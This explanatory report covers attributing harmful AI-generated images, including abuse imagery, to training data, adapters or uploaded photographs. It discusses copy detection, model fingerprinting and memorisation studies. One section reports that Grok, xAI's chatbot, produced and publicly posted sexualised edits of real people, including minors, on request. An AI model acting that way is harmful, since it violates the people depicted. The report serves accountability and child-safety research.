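# Tracing harmful AI-generated images back to their training data

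## What it means to trace an image to its training data

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures, usually from a short written request called a prompt. Its developers train it on a very large collection of existing pictures, most of which nobody at the company has looked at. Tracing an output to its training data means working out which of those pictures are relevant to that output, and how. Part of this work is training data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example influenced a given output. The rest is more like investigative and legal work, since someone has to find out how the picture was made, search the collection for material that should never have been included, and decide who is responsible for the result.

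Tracing an image to its training data matters most when the image does harm. Web collections contain private photographs and copyrighted work. In LAION-5B, the best-known public collection, auditors also found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. People may then say that a harmful output "came from" such pictures. That phrase can express at least four different claims, and proving one often proves nothing about the others.

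### How a diffusion model learns and generates

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The best current generators of images, audio and video use this method, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026). Much later work builds on the version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

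Their training loop is short. The program draws a picture at random from the training set, draws one of 1,000 noise levels, and mixes the picture with random static:

noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a depends on the level. At the lowest level, the program multiplies the noise by 0.01, and a viewer would hardly notice it. At the highest, it multiplies the original by about 0.006, and the original is no longer visible. A neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights) takes in the noisy picture and the level and estimates the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added, squares the differences, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it repeats the process with another picture.

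Generation reverses this process. The program starts from a frame of pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Ho and colleagues use 1,000 of these steps. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, displays the intermediate frames. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a law article, reproduces a series in which an archaeologist with a whip and a fedora gradually emerges from the noise.

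The starting noise is the seed. With the same model and settings, the same seed gives the same image, provided any fresh noise added along the way is also the same. Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, treat all this randomness as a single input and point out that holding it constant makes the output deterministic. Researchers can therefore run two different models with the same randomness and compare the images.

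The network receives the prompt as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or texts, arranged so that similar items lie close together. During training, each picture comes with a caption. A text encoder turns the caption into embeddings, which the network uses to help work out what lies under the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, did this with cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture draw more heavily on some words than on others. They also greatly reduced the computing needed by shrinking each picture to a compact code, running the diffusion on the code, and expanding the result. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open model, began as an extension of their work. Some newer generators use a variant called flow matching, in which, as *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) explains, the network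 learns a field of directions leading from noise to picture instead of the noise itself.

An ordinary diffusion model does not use its training images while it generates, so the developer could delete them all after training and the model would work as before. An enormous number of images each changed the model's weights slightly during training, and the weights hold no record of which image caused which change. Sometimes a model reproduces a training image so closely that the output counts as a copy, which is called memorisation. Tracing is easy in those cases, but usually there is no original to find.

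### What a web-scale dataset holds

A web-scale dataset is a collection of millions or billions of captioned images gathered automatically from the web. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the German non-profit LAION built one. LAION began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pulled out images that had alt-text, the short description that a site attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines, to use as captions. It then computed embeddings of every picture and caption with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in a shared space, so that a photograph of a terrier is close to the word "terrier". LAION discarded pairs whose embeddings were too far apart (a cosine similarity below 0.28 for English captions, 0.26 for the rest), which left 5.85 billion of about 50 billion candidates.

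The published dataset is a table that contains no pictures. Each row holds an identifying number, a link to a picture, its caption, its height and width, the similarity score, and two further scores between 0 and 1. One estimates whether the picture is pornographic or sexualised (NSFW, "not safe for work"), and the other whether it has a watermark. The NSFW detector flagged 3% of the images. LAION kept the entries for potentially offensive pictures, with their tags, so that users could do their own filtering.

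Developers use scores like these to decide what a model trains on. LAION also rated pictures for beauty with an automatic predictor, and Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on the subset it selected. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited this predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. About 1.2 billion English-captioned pictures scored 4.5 or more, but only about 625,000 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for "high quality". Pictures were more likely than chance to reach 6.5 if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. A picture can therefore be in LAION-5B but not in a given model's training data, because its score was too low.

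An image can also fail to reach the model because it is no longer online. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the links, which can stop working. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried to download 12.8 million entries from CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion entries, in April 2025. All the links had worked in March 2023, but 21.4% now failed. Of those failures, 35% were dead links, and in another 19% the server refused permission.

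A link that still works may be worse than a dead one, since it can lead to a different picture under the old caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared the pictures behind LAION-400M, an earlier set of about 400 million, with their original embeddings, and counted 183 million as modified by August 2022. That number likely overstates how many pictures were replaced, because any similarity below 0.99 counted as a change, and resizing or recompression alone could probably cause that. Nothing malicious was found among the few thousand web domains sampled. But domains expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put any picture at the old address.

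The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A cryptographic hash changes if a single bit of the file changes, so it catches every substitution but also flags images that a site has harmlessly re-encoded. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so it survives resizing, but someone may be able to fool it deliberately. Both kinds also let a search program recognise known illegal images without anyone having to view them. LAION published hashes with LAION-5B, but Carlini and colleagues note that it computed them from the text of the link and caption, so they cannot show whether the picture has changed.

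So saying that an image "was in the dataset" is a claim about a particular day. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about a tenth of its LAION links were dead, and acknowledged that it could not guarantee that every picture it had labelled as training data for Stable Diffusion had been used to train the model.

### The people between a photograph and an output

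Suppose a woman photographs her Bedlington terrier and posts the picture on her blog. She is both the photographer and the uploader. When a picture shows a person, these roles are often split, and the person shown may not know that anybody posted it. The company that hosts her blog sets the terms for crawlers. Common Crawl archives the page, LAION selects the picture and lists it, and a platform such as Hugging Face distributes the list. A model developer then downloads the listed pictures and trains a model on them.

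The next person in the chain may be the maker of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes what a base model can generate. The maker trains the adapter on a few images, perhaps twenty photographs of one dog, without changing the base model's own weights. Anyone who has the base model can then load the file and generate images of that dog. For those images, the twenty photographs can matter more than the billions of pictures used to train the base model, and they may not be listed in any public dataset. The last two people in the chain are the host, who offers models and adapters for download or runs them as a service, and the user, who types the prompt.

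Each of these people can say that another is responsible. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of LAION's authors replied that the website was responsible, since the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". Getting the website to delete the records might not have been enough either. In CommonPool, the same team found a document showing a US social security number. An account in the holder's own name had apparently posted it on social media, but CommonPool had picked it up from a copy on a second site, so deleting the original post would not have kept it out of the dataset.

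A dataset may also be used in ways its creators did not intend. LAION recommended its dataset for academic research only, but Stability AI trained a widely used model on it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright, argues that one actor's choice can change the liability of another far down the supply chain, so an infringement analysis has to consider the whole chain.

### Four claims in one phrase

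A user types "a Bedlington terrier on a beach" and gets an image of a grey, woolly dog at the water's edge. The woman in Northumberland sees it and says it came from her photograph. Her claim could mean several things.

She might be making a membership claim, meaning that her photograph was in the dataset. We may learn very little from this claim even if it is true. Suppose her picture shows the dog asleep under a kitchen table, and the dataset has thousands of other Bedlingtons. The output looks nothing like her picture, and a model trained without it would very likely have made much the same dog. If she had also released the photograph for any use, nobody has wronged her.

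She might mean that the output resembles her photograph. If she took it last week, long after the developer had finished training, the likeness is a coincidence, which is possible because groomers clip Bedlingtons to much the same outline and grey beaches look alike. A match down to the individual pebbles would suggest that the model had memorised the photograph, and so that the photograph was in the training data. The value of a resemblance as evidence depends on how close and specific it is.

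The counterfactual claim is that the output would have been different without her photograph. Dai and Gifford's procedure for testing this is to remove the picture from the training data, retrain, run the new model from the same noise, and compare the two outputs. Strictly, the claim can only be true if someone trained on the picture, but the picture need not be listed in a public dataset or look like the output. Suppose she gave an adapter maker an unpublished photograph of a foggy harbour to train on. The photograph shows no dog or beach, but without it the adapter might have produced the terrier on a sunny afternoon. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, make the general point that some training images may account for an output's background and others for the object in the foreground, and they warn that visual similarity is not a reliable guide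 to influence. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, report the same from work on image classifiers, where similarity search found closer lookalikes than a method based on retraining but was worse at predicting the effect of removing the pictures.

A group of images can have counterfactual influence, the change that removal and retraining would bring, even when no single image in it does. Removing every image of a Bedlington terrier may cause the model to lose the breed, but removing any one probably has no visible effect. Duplicates add to the problem, because removing one copy may change nothing while others remain. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that LAION-5B contains 700 million duplicate images. Training also involves chance, so two models can differ somewhat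 even when trained on the same data. A small difference after retraining is weak evidence of influence unless one knows how large a difference chance alone would make.

Last, she might mean that someone is answerable to her or to others for the picture. If the user puts the woolly dog in an advertisement for puppies that do not exist, he is answerable to the people who send him deposits, even if her photograph was never in any dataset, looks quite unlike the output and had no effect on it. The responsibility claim depends on what people did, knew and owed to each other. The other three claims can be relevant to it, but none of them is enough to decide it, and the legal duties vary with the actor and the country.

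### Who asks, and for which claim

A person whose photographs someone has turned into a sexual image mostly wants to know who did it (responsibility) and whether her pictures are still in datasets that could let it happen again (membership). Investigators need to establish whether a picture shows a real child who may be in danger, and who made it. A ranking of influential training images will seldom help them much. A developer who wants to stop the harmful outputs needs the counterfactual claim, which describes how outputs would change if certain images, preferably whole groups of them, were left out of training. This helps the developer decide what to remove.

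Courts have become involved mainly through copyright suits against LAION and Stability AI, where both copying pictures and using them in training can be at issue. Many artists want credit or payment. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), which is about language models, similarly defines attribution as connecting generated content to the people who created the training data. Paying royalties would require more than showing that an image was in the training set, because dividing the money depends on how much each image influenced the output. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that needs differ so much that a single solution is neither possible nor desirable. That reasoning readily applies to images too.

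Most of these people are outsiders. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) contrasts the developer, who has the model and the details of its training, with the "external attributor", who can do only what the developer's disclosures allow. Those disclosures have become less detailed. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for early Stable Diffusion, but Taylor and colleagues observe that the documentation for a 2024 version mentions little more than "a wide variety of data". Cheng and colleagues, who study language models, see strong reasons for developers to withhold training data, since publishing it would help competitors and invite lawsuits.

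Even full access to a model and its training set would not be enough at present. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony judge current attribution methods too unreliable for real-world use, though their own method beat the existing ones by a wide margin on three datasets (*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, 2026). An artist or a victim typically starts with only a single image file and whatever information its maker left in it.

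## Finding out how the image was made

Before searching any training data, an investigator who has only the file needs to know which model made the picture and what the model worked from. In the earlier example of the woolly dog on the beach, the model might have memorised a photograph of a Bedlington by the sea and reproduced it. It might have learned Bedlingtons from some pictures and beaches from others, and combined them. Someone might have trained an adapter on snapshots of this particular dog. Or the user might have uploaded a photograph of the dog in a garden and asked for a beach instead.

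The four pictures could look much the same. But a search of the pretraining data, the large collection the developer used to train the base model, is likely to find an original only if the model copied one.

### Where the source material lies

If the model copied a picture, the source is in its pretraining data. A sign of copying is a match in details that nobody would put in a prompt, such as the arrangement of the pebbles. Searching the dataset is the right way to start, and researchers have tests for near-copies. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because links in the dataset stop working and developers may not disclose what they trained on.

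If the model combined things it had learned separately, there is no original to find. The image draws on perhaps thousands of pictures, none of which need look like it. Nothing in the image shows that it was made this way, so an investigator mostly reaches that conclusion by ruling out the other explanations. A search can still show whether the dataset held many pictures of Bedlingtons and of beaches, and so whether the model could have produced the image without an adapter or an upload.

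An adapter's training material is in its maker's own folder, and the best evidence is the adapter file. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) that such a file sometimes contains the captions or file names of its training images. An output's metadata may also record the model, software and adapters used to make it, but this metadata is easily lost, and people can often remove it entirely.

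The same report describes a survivor the charity calls Olivia, who was sexually abused between the ages of three and eight. Pictures of the abuse have circulated ever since. She is now in her twenties, and analysts have found adapters that offenders trained on those pictures. One forum they examined in December 2025 had 202 models, some reproducing the likenesses of identified victims and others those of child actors or young athletes. In cases like these, searching the pretraining data can mislead. If LAION-5B also contains pictures of the same child, the investigator will find them and may blame the dataset for a likeness that came from the adapter.

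If the image was made by editing a photograph, the source is the photograph the user gave the model. The face, the lighting or part of the background often carries over into the new image, so the original photograph is the best evidence. It is more likely to be on the victim's social media page or the user's phone than in a training set. If a company ran the model on its own servers, it may have kept the upload, the prompt and the account details.

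Real cases mix these routes. An adapter adds the dog, while the base model supplies the beach. An editing tool keeps a face from the uploaded photograph and fills in the rest from what it learned in training. So finding the adapter or the photograph usually explains only part of the image.

### Combining concepts

Combination matters most for tracing because it lets a model produce something that none of its training pictures showed. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) points out that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two "even without having seen any CSAM". The Internet Watch Foundation gives the same explanation of how general-purpose models can generate abuse imagery when they lack effective safeguards.

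An abusive output is therefore not evidence of abusive training data. Deleting every abuse image from a dataset, which a developer should do anyway, may still leave the model able to produce more. For this reason, Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and the organisation All Tech Is Human recommend also removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* was the first paper to test whether this filtering works.

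Blame is also harder to place when a model combines sources. The sources may be huge numbers of family photographs and lawful pornographic images of adults, and the people who posted them may have done nothing wrong. As with the Bedlingtons, any counterfactual influence probably comes from a whole category of pictures. The developer's decision to train one model on both categories is the one worth examining.

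In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a report from the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, showed that people were already using open-source image models to make CSAM. That December, Thiel (2023) acknowledged in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the earlier work had assumed the models were combining two concepts, "such as child and explicit act", and had not learned from abuse images directly. Thiel's new investigation cast doubt on that assumption. It identified hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Some of the images had come from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

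This finding showed that CSAM was in the dataset, but not how much it influenced what models generate. The Blaze, an American news site, nevertheless reported that AI systems were learning to generate such images because their training data included photographs of abuse. Thiel's December report was more careful. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it says that the amount of CSAM in the dataset does not necessarily mean that it drastically influences outputs, beyond what the model can do by combining concepts. The report adds that "it likely does still exert influence", and singles out repeated copies of the same picture because they reinforce images of specific victims.

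I find no reason in these numbers to drop either explanation.

Thiel's report estimates that a copy of LAION-5B downloaded in late 2023 contained thousands of illegal images. Even 5,000 would be less than one in a million of the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures, so it is plausible that the model produces abuse images mostly by combining what it learned from other pictures. But a small share can still matter, especially if it contains many copies of a few pictures. Measuring its effect would require retraining the model without the abuse images, not just searching the dataset.

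### When the user supplies the photograph

In the last days of 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. X had just added a feature that let users edit any posted image with one click. A user could ask Grok to put a stranger in a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok would often post the result publicly.

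In such a case the source photograph is easy to find, since it is on X, sometimes in the same thread as the output. Searching LAION-5B for it would be a waste of time, because the photograph need not have been in a training set and one taken that morning would have worked as well. Grok's training gave it the ability to draw a body that the photograph did not show. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into abuse images. They most need to know who supplied the pictures and why the service accepted the request.

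The best-known figures on the episode come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as photorealistic and sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. To count sexualised images of children, the researchers used an AI-assisted search and then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101, which scales up to about 23,000.

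A sample of 20,000 is large enough that chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million. The estimate of 23,000 for children rests on only 101 images, and the usual arithmetic for a random sample gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Chance matters less than the definition of "sexualised", which covered any picture of someone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The 3 million therefore include many pictures that are legal and contain no nudity. The 23,000 is not a count of CSAM, which the researchers took steps to avoid viewing.

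They also did not capture the prompts or the original photographs. A picture of a woman in a bikini might therefore be an edit of her office portrait, an edit of a holiday photo in which she already wore one, or a picture of no particular person that Grok made from a written prompt. The estimate is a good guide to how much sexualised imagery Grok produced, but it does not show how much of it began with an uploaded photograph or how many of the people shown had consented. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added limits on undressing people five days later.

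### What the Internet Watch Foundation's figures leave out

The most widely quoted figures on AI-generated abuse imagery have the same gap. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026), published by the Internet Watch Foundation in October, reported that analysts had found more such images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, puts the numbers at 6,310 and 4,512. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The number of videos had already risen far more sharply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

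These figures count what analysts found and assessed. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that its video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. In 2025, reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, but the number of images and videos rose by only about 14%, to 8,029. Each report contained an average of 16 items, so a few large finds could change the annual total substantially. Analysts can't see most material on private devices and encrypted networks.

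The charity mentions both altering existing abuse pictures and making new ones with simple prompts, but doesn't say how common each is. The rise from 4,512 to 6,310 could reflect more adapters, more editing, better base models or more searching by analysts, so it isn't evidence that pretraining datasets have become worse.

The way analysts recognise AI-generated images may also bias the count. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), they look for signs including obvious mistakes in the picture and what the victim says about it. Many recent pictures have no obvious mistakes, and the Internet Watch Foundation acknowledges that its experts can often identify some of them only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. A flawless picture of a child whom nobody recognises could easily pass for a photograph. If that happens often, the figures will over-represent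 pictures of known victims, which tend to be made with adapters or by editing photographs, and under-represent pictures that a model made by combination alone.

Children's own reports are somewhat more informative. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s confidentially report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). A child who recognises her own face has good reason to suspect that someone made the image from her photographs. But that person could have used an editing app or trained an adapter, and the figures also include images edited without AI.

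### Recognising the model from the image

When an image has no log or metadata, its pixels may still help identify the model that made it. Generators leave faint statistical traces in their outputs. Researchers call these traces passive fingerprints because they are unintentional, unlike watermarks, which developers add. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) distinguish two ways of using them. In a closed-world test, the investigator has a list of candidate models and assumes that one of them made the image. In an open-world test, the investigator asks whether one particular model made it, and the true source may be a model that nobody has examined.

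A closed-world method always attributes a picture to one of its candidates, even if the picture came from something else. High accuracy on a short list of candidates therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a picture from the open web.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, use the part of the generator that shrinks a picture to a compact code and expands it again, called an autoencoder. A picture that came out of a given autoencoder tends to survive another trip through it better than a picture from elsewhere. Earlier methods measured this with a single number, such as the total change in the pixels. Wang and colleagues send the picture through twice and record what changes each time. They split both sets of changes into 16 bands, from broad shapes to fine detail, in each of the three colour channels, and compute for every band:

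response = log(energy of the first change) − log(energy of the second change)

The result is a profile of 48 numbers. A positive number means the second trip changed that band less than the first did. The program then compares the profile with those of 100 reference pictures from each candidate model, including versions that the researchers compressed, blurred or otherwise processed.

This method identified the correct model for 99.8% of unaltered pictures from seven known models. Accuracy fell to about 85% after a single operation such as compression or resizing, and to 87% for pictures that had been shared through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook. About one in eight shared pictures was therefore attributed to the wrong model, even though the correct one was always among the candidates.

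Compression does this damage because it discards small pixel differences that viewers wouldn't notice, and the traces are in those differences. Repeated processing does more damage. Wang and colleagues measured how often a picture from the target model would score higher than one from elsewhere, where 0.5 is chance. The figure fell from 0.98 after one operation to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. A picture that several people have saved, cropped and reposted may have been through more than three operations.

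Yao and Juarez explain that someone who knows how a public detector works can alter a picture to remove its fingerprint, or forge one so that the picture appears to come from a different model. Forgery is especially worrying in an inquiry into responsibility because it could direct suspicion at the wrong company. To prevent such tampering, they keep part of the test secret. For each candidate model, the examiner secretly chooses some pixel positions and trains a small network to predict the pixels there. The candidate whose network makes the smallest errors on the picture is the likely source. On a pool of 12 generators, the method was 99.17% accurate, and the attacks they tried succeeded about 1% of the time or less. However, they tested only generators of face images and assumed that attackers would not learn the secret part of the test.

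Even a correct answer may identify only a family of models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably separate models that share an autoencoder, as many relatives of one base model do. Most adapters ordinarily leave the autoencoder unchanged, so the method should also struggle to tell their pictures from the base model's. It also needs a copy of the autoencoder, which the developer of a closed model may not release, whereas Yao and Juarez's method needs only the model's outputs.

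An investigator who knows which model family produced an image can tell which training data to search. If the image came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, the investigator can search LAION's datasets for a matching picture. The family doesn't show how the image was made, because the same model can copy or combine material from its training data, run with an adapter, or edit an uploaded picture.

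## Testing whether the image copies a training image

Suppose the woolly dog on the beach came from an early version of Stable Diffusion. The strongest trace an investigator could find in LAION's lists is a near-copy of the image. To test for one, the investigator searches the dataset for the pictures closest to the output, compares them with the output using a model built to recognise copies, and looks at the best matches. Finally, the investigator generates the image again from other seeds to see whether the copy appears again.

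### Searching and comparing

Comparing the output with billions of pictures pixel by pixel would take far too long, and a single crop or flip would defeat it. Search programs compare embeddings instead, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (size of a × size of b)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers, and the size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0.

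The choice of embedding matters because some embeddings group images by subject. CLIP, which LAION used to build its collection, places any picture of a terrier near any other. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines copies more narrowly, as images that come from the same two-dimensional source, so two separate photographs of one dog are not copies. The paper's model, SSCD, is trained on pictures that a program has cropped, flipped, blurred, recompressed or overlaid with text and emoji. Training brings the embedding of each altered picture close to that of the original and pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart. Much of the later research on copying uses SSCD.

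Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared ten embedding models on ten collections of pictures in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* For one collection, they masked all but a square patch of each picture and had a diffusion model fill in the missing 80%. SSCD scored 96 out of 100 for accuracy at finding the original, and a version of CLIP scored 9.

Even SSCD has trouble with partial copies, because it summarizes the whole picture in one list of numbers, called an embedding. If a model took the dog from one photograph and the beach from another, the output could hardly score very high against both, since the two photographs would then have to resemble each other. To address this, Somepalli and colleagues split some embeddings into pieces and used the best score among the pieces. *Results and Findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* reports that the hardest cases in a contest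 for copy detectors were severe crops and pictures laid over unrelated ones, with some of the pixels altered as well.

A slower program can then check the shortlist. *Vector search with small radiuses* (Szilvasy, Mazaré and Douze, 2024) describes one that picks out distinctive points in both pictures and tests whether a single combination of shifting, turning and resizing moves the points in the first onto those in the second. It requires at least ten matching points, of which a quarter (in the relaxed setting) or three quarters (in the strict one) must fit that combination. A person then has to look at the results.

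### Where to set the threshold

Whoever runs the test has to choose how high a similarity score counts as a match. Raising the threshold excludes more images that merely look alike, but it also excludes more copies that the model has recoloured, cropped or reproduced only in part.

SSCD's makers recommend a similarity threshold of 0.75, at which about 90% of the pairs it flags in their benchmark are true copies. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used that threshold to remove duplicates from an open dataset whose final version has 103.8 million images. In the samples they inspected by eye, pairs above 0.75 were crops, flips and recolourings of one picture, while pairs below it were only related, such as different frames from one series. But they also found two bar charts, made from the same template with completely different data, that scored 0.92. A threshold high enough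 to exclude the charts would also exclude many real copies.

Researchers who study generated images often use a lower threshold, because a model seldom reproduces a picture exactly. Somepalli and colleagues looked at outputs that scored above 0.5. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses 0.7, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) uses 0.3 to select prompts for one of its tests. A count of "copies" therefore means little without the threshold. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) argues for treating copying as a matter of degree, and notes a shortage of large, labelled collections of copies made by diffusion models. Without such collections, researchers can't measure precisely how often a given threshold misclassifies generated images.

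A single threshold also treats every picture alike, although some pictures have far more lookalikes than others. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set a very strict limit on pixel differences in a collection of tiny images, and nearly everything that passed was blue sky or green landscape. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which Pizzi and colleagues also used:

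adjusted similarity = similarity to the candidate − average similarity to the closest pictures in a background collection

A picture of a blue sky resembles many background pictures, so the correction removes most of its score. The correction raised the accuracy of one SSCD model from 61.5 to 72.5 out of 100 on Pizzi and colleagues' benchmark, but it can hide a true copy of a commonplace picture.

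### Five billion comparisons

False matches multiply with the size of the dataset. Morra and Lamberti (2019), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Near-duplicate Image Detection*, estimate that realistic uses can require a false-match rate as low as one in a billion. The arithmetic is simple:

expected false candidates = pictures searched × false-match rate

A search of five billion images returns five false candidates on average if the false-match rate is one in a billion per image, and 5,000 if the rate is one in a million.

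The second rate is close to the rate in a real search. Szilvasy and colleagues compared 100,000 photographs with 10 million others and kept the closest million of the trillion pairs. About 10% of those passed the relaxed geometric check. The other 900,000 were false candidates, or 0.9 per million comparisons. At that rate, searching five billion pictures for a match to one output would produce 4,500 false candidates. Their machine could check 85 pairs a second, so 4,500 would take under a minute. Checking all five billion would take nearly two years, so the embedding search has to come first.

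These figures are averages, and the matches are unevenly spread. At a cut-off equivalent to a similarity of 0.5, 92% of the photographs had no match, while about ten had more than 2,000 each. The collection contained long runs of surveillance frames and game templates. A search for a distinctive image may therefore return no matches, while a search for a plain sunset may return a great many. To keep the chance of any false match in the whole search below 1%, the false-match rate per comparison would have to be two in a trillion. A high score alone is only a reason to compare fine details, such as individual pebbles.

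### Regenerating from other seeds

An investigator who has the model and the prompt can run the prompt again with different seeds. If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach, the results should normally show different dogs on different beaches. If the same pebbles keep appearing, the model has probably memorised a training image.

Nasr and colleagues turned this into a test that works without searching the dataset. They generated 500 images for each prompt and cut each image into 16 tiles. They counted two images as near-identical only if every pair of corresponding tiles was close, because comparing whole images had matched pictures that shared only a grey background. If at least ten of the 500 images were near-identical to one another, they predicted that the model had copied a training image.

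Testing a prompt with too few seeds can miss a copy. Somepalli and colleagues found that adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* uses 20 seeds for each prompt, which would miss a copy that frequent only about 1% of the time. But Nasr and colleagues' test can detect copies that appear in as few as 2% of images, and 20 seeds would miss a copy that rare about two-thirds of the time.

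An investigator who doesn't have the prompt can try the caption of the matching training image. Repeated outputs don't always indicate copying, because any competent model should draw much the same French flag every time.

### How much the early models copied

Somepalli and colleagues ran one of the two founding experiments in 2022. They drew 9,000 captions at random from a LAION subset of 12 million pictures, gave them to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and searched the same subset for the closest match to each output. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5. Many of these reused a background or an object and changed the rest. No output matched the picture whose caption had prompted it.

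The 1.88% could be too high as an estimate of copying in ordinary use, because the researchers took their prompts from training captions, which may contain phrases that make the model reproduce a memorised picture. It could also be too low, because they searched less than 0.6% of the training data. For example, the model reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they searched.

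Nasr and colleagues looked for copies of whole pictures. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, 175 million in all. Of the images that their test flagged, 94 were within a fixed pixel distance of a training image. They found 13 more near-copies by eye among the 1,000 strongest candidates, and they give the total as 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, even though they had picked the captions most likely to produce copies. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the copied images.

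The two results are compatible because a sofa in a new room counts as copying in the first experiment but not in the second. A recognisable new portrait of Barack Obama would not count in the second either, though it might still harm him.

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and found copies for 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated prompts. They conclude that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Imagen's top 1,000 prompts are a more extreme group than Stable Diffusion's top 350,000. Their test on unusual pictures is more persuasive. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. Each of the 500 appeared in Imagen's training set only once, so a model can copy a picture that has no duplicates.

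### Why duplicates get copied

Duplicates make copying much more likely. Each time the training program selects a picture, it adjusts the model's weights to remove noise from that picture a little better. A picture that appears 100 times in the dataset gets 100 times as many adjustments as one that appears once. Nearly all the copied pictures that Nasr and colleagues measured had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although their choice of captions favoured such pictures. Even 100 duplicates make up less than one millionth of a set of 160 million images.

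Somepalli and colleagues also found that the pictures behind their close matches appeared 34.1 times on average in the training data, against 11.6 for a random picture. But copying seems to depend on how large a share of the training each picture gets. They point out that if every picture appeared 1,000 times, the same amount of training would give the same model as if each appeared once. They also trained models on a few hundred or a few thousand faces, with few if any duplicates, and those models copied too. The model trained on 300 faces copied constantly, while one trained on the full set of 30,000 showed no sign of exact copying.

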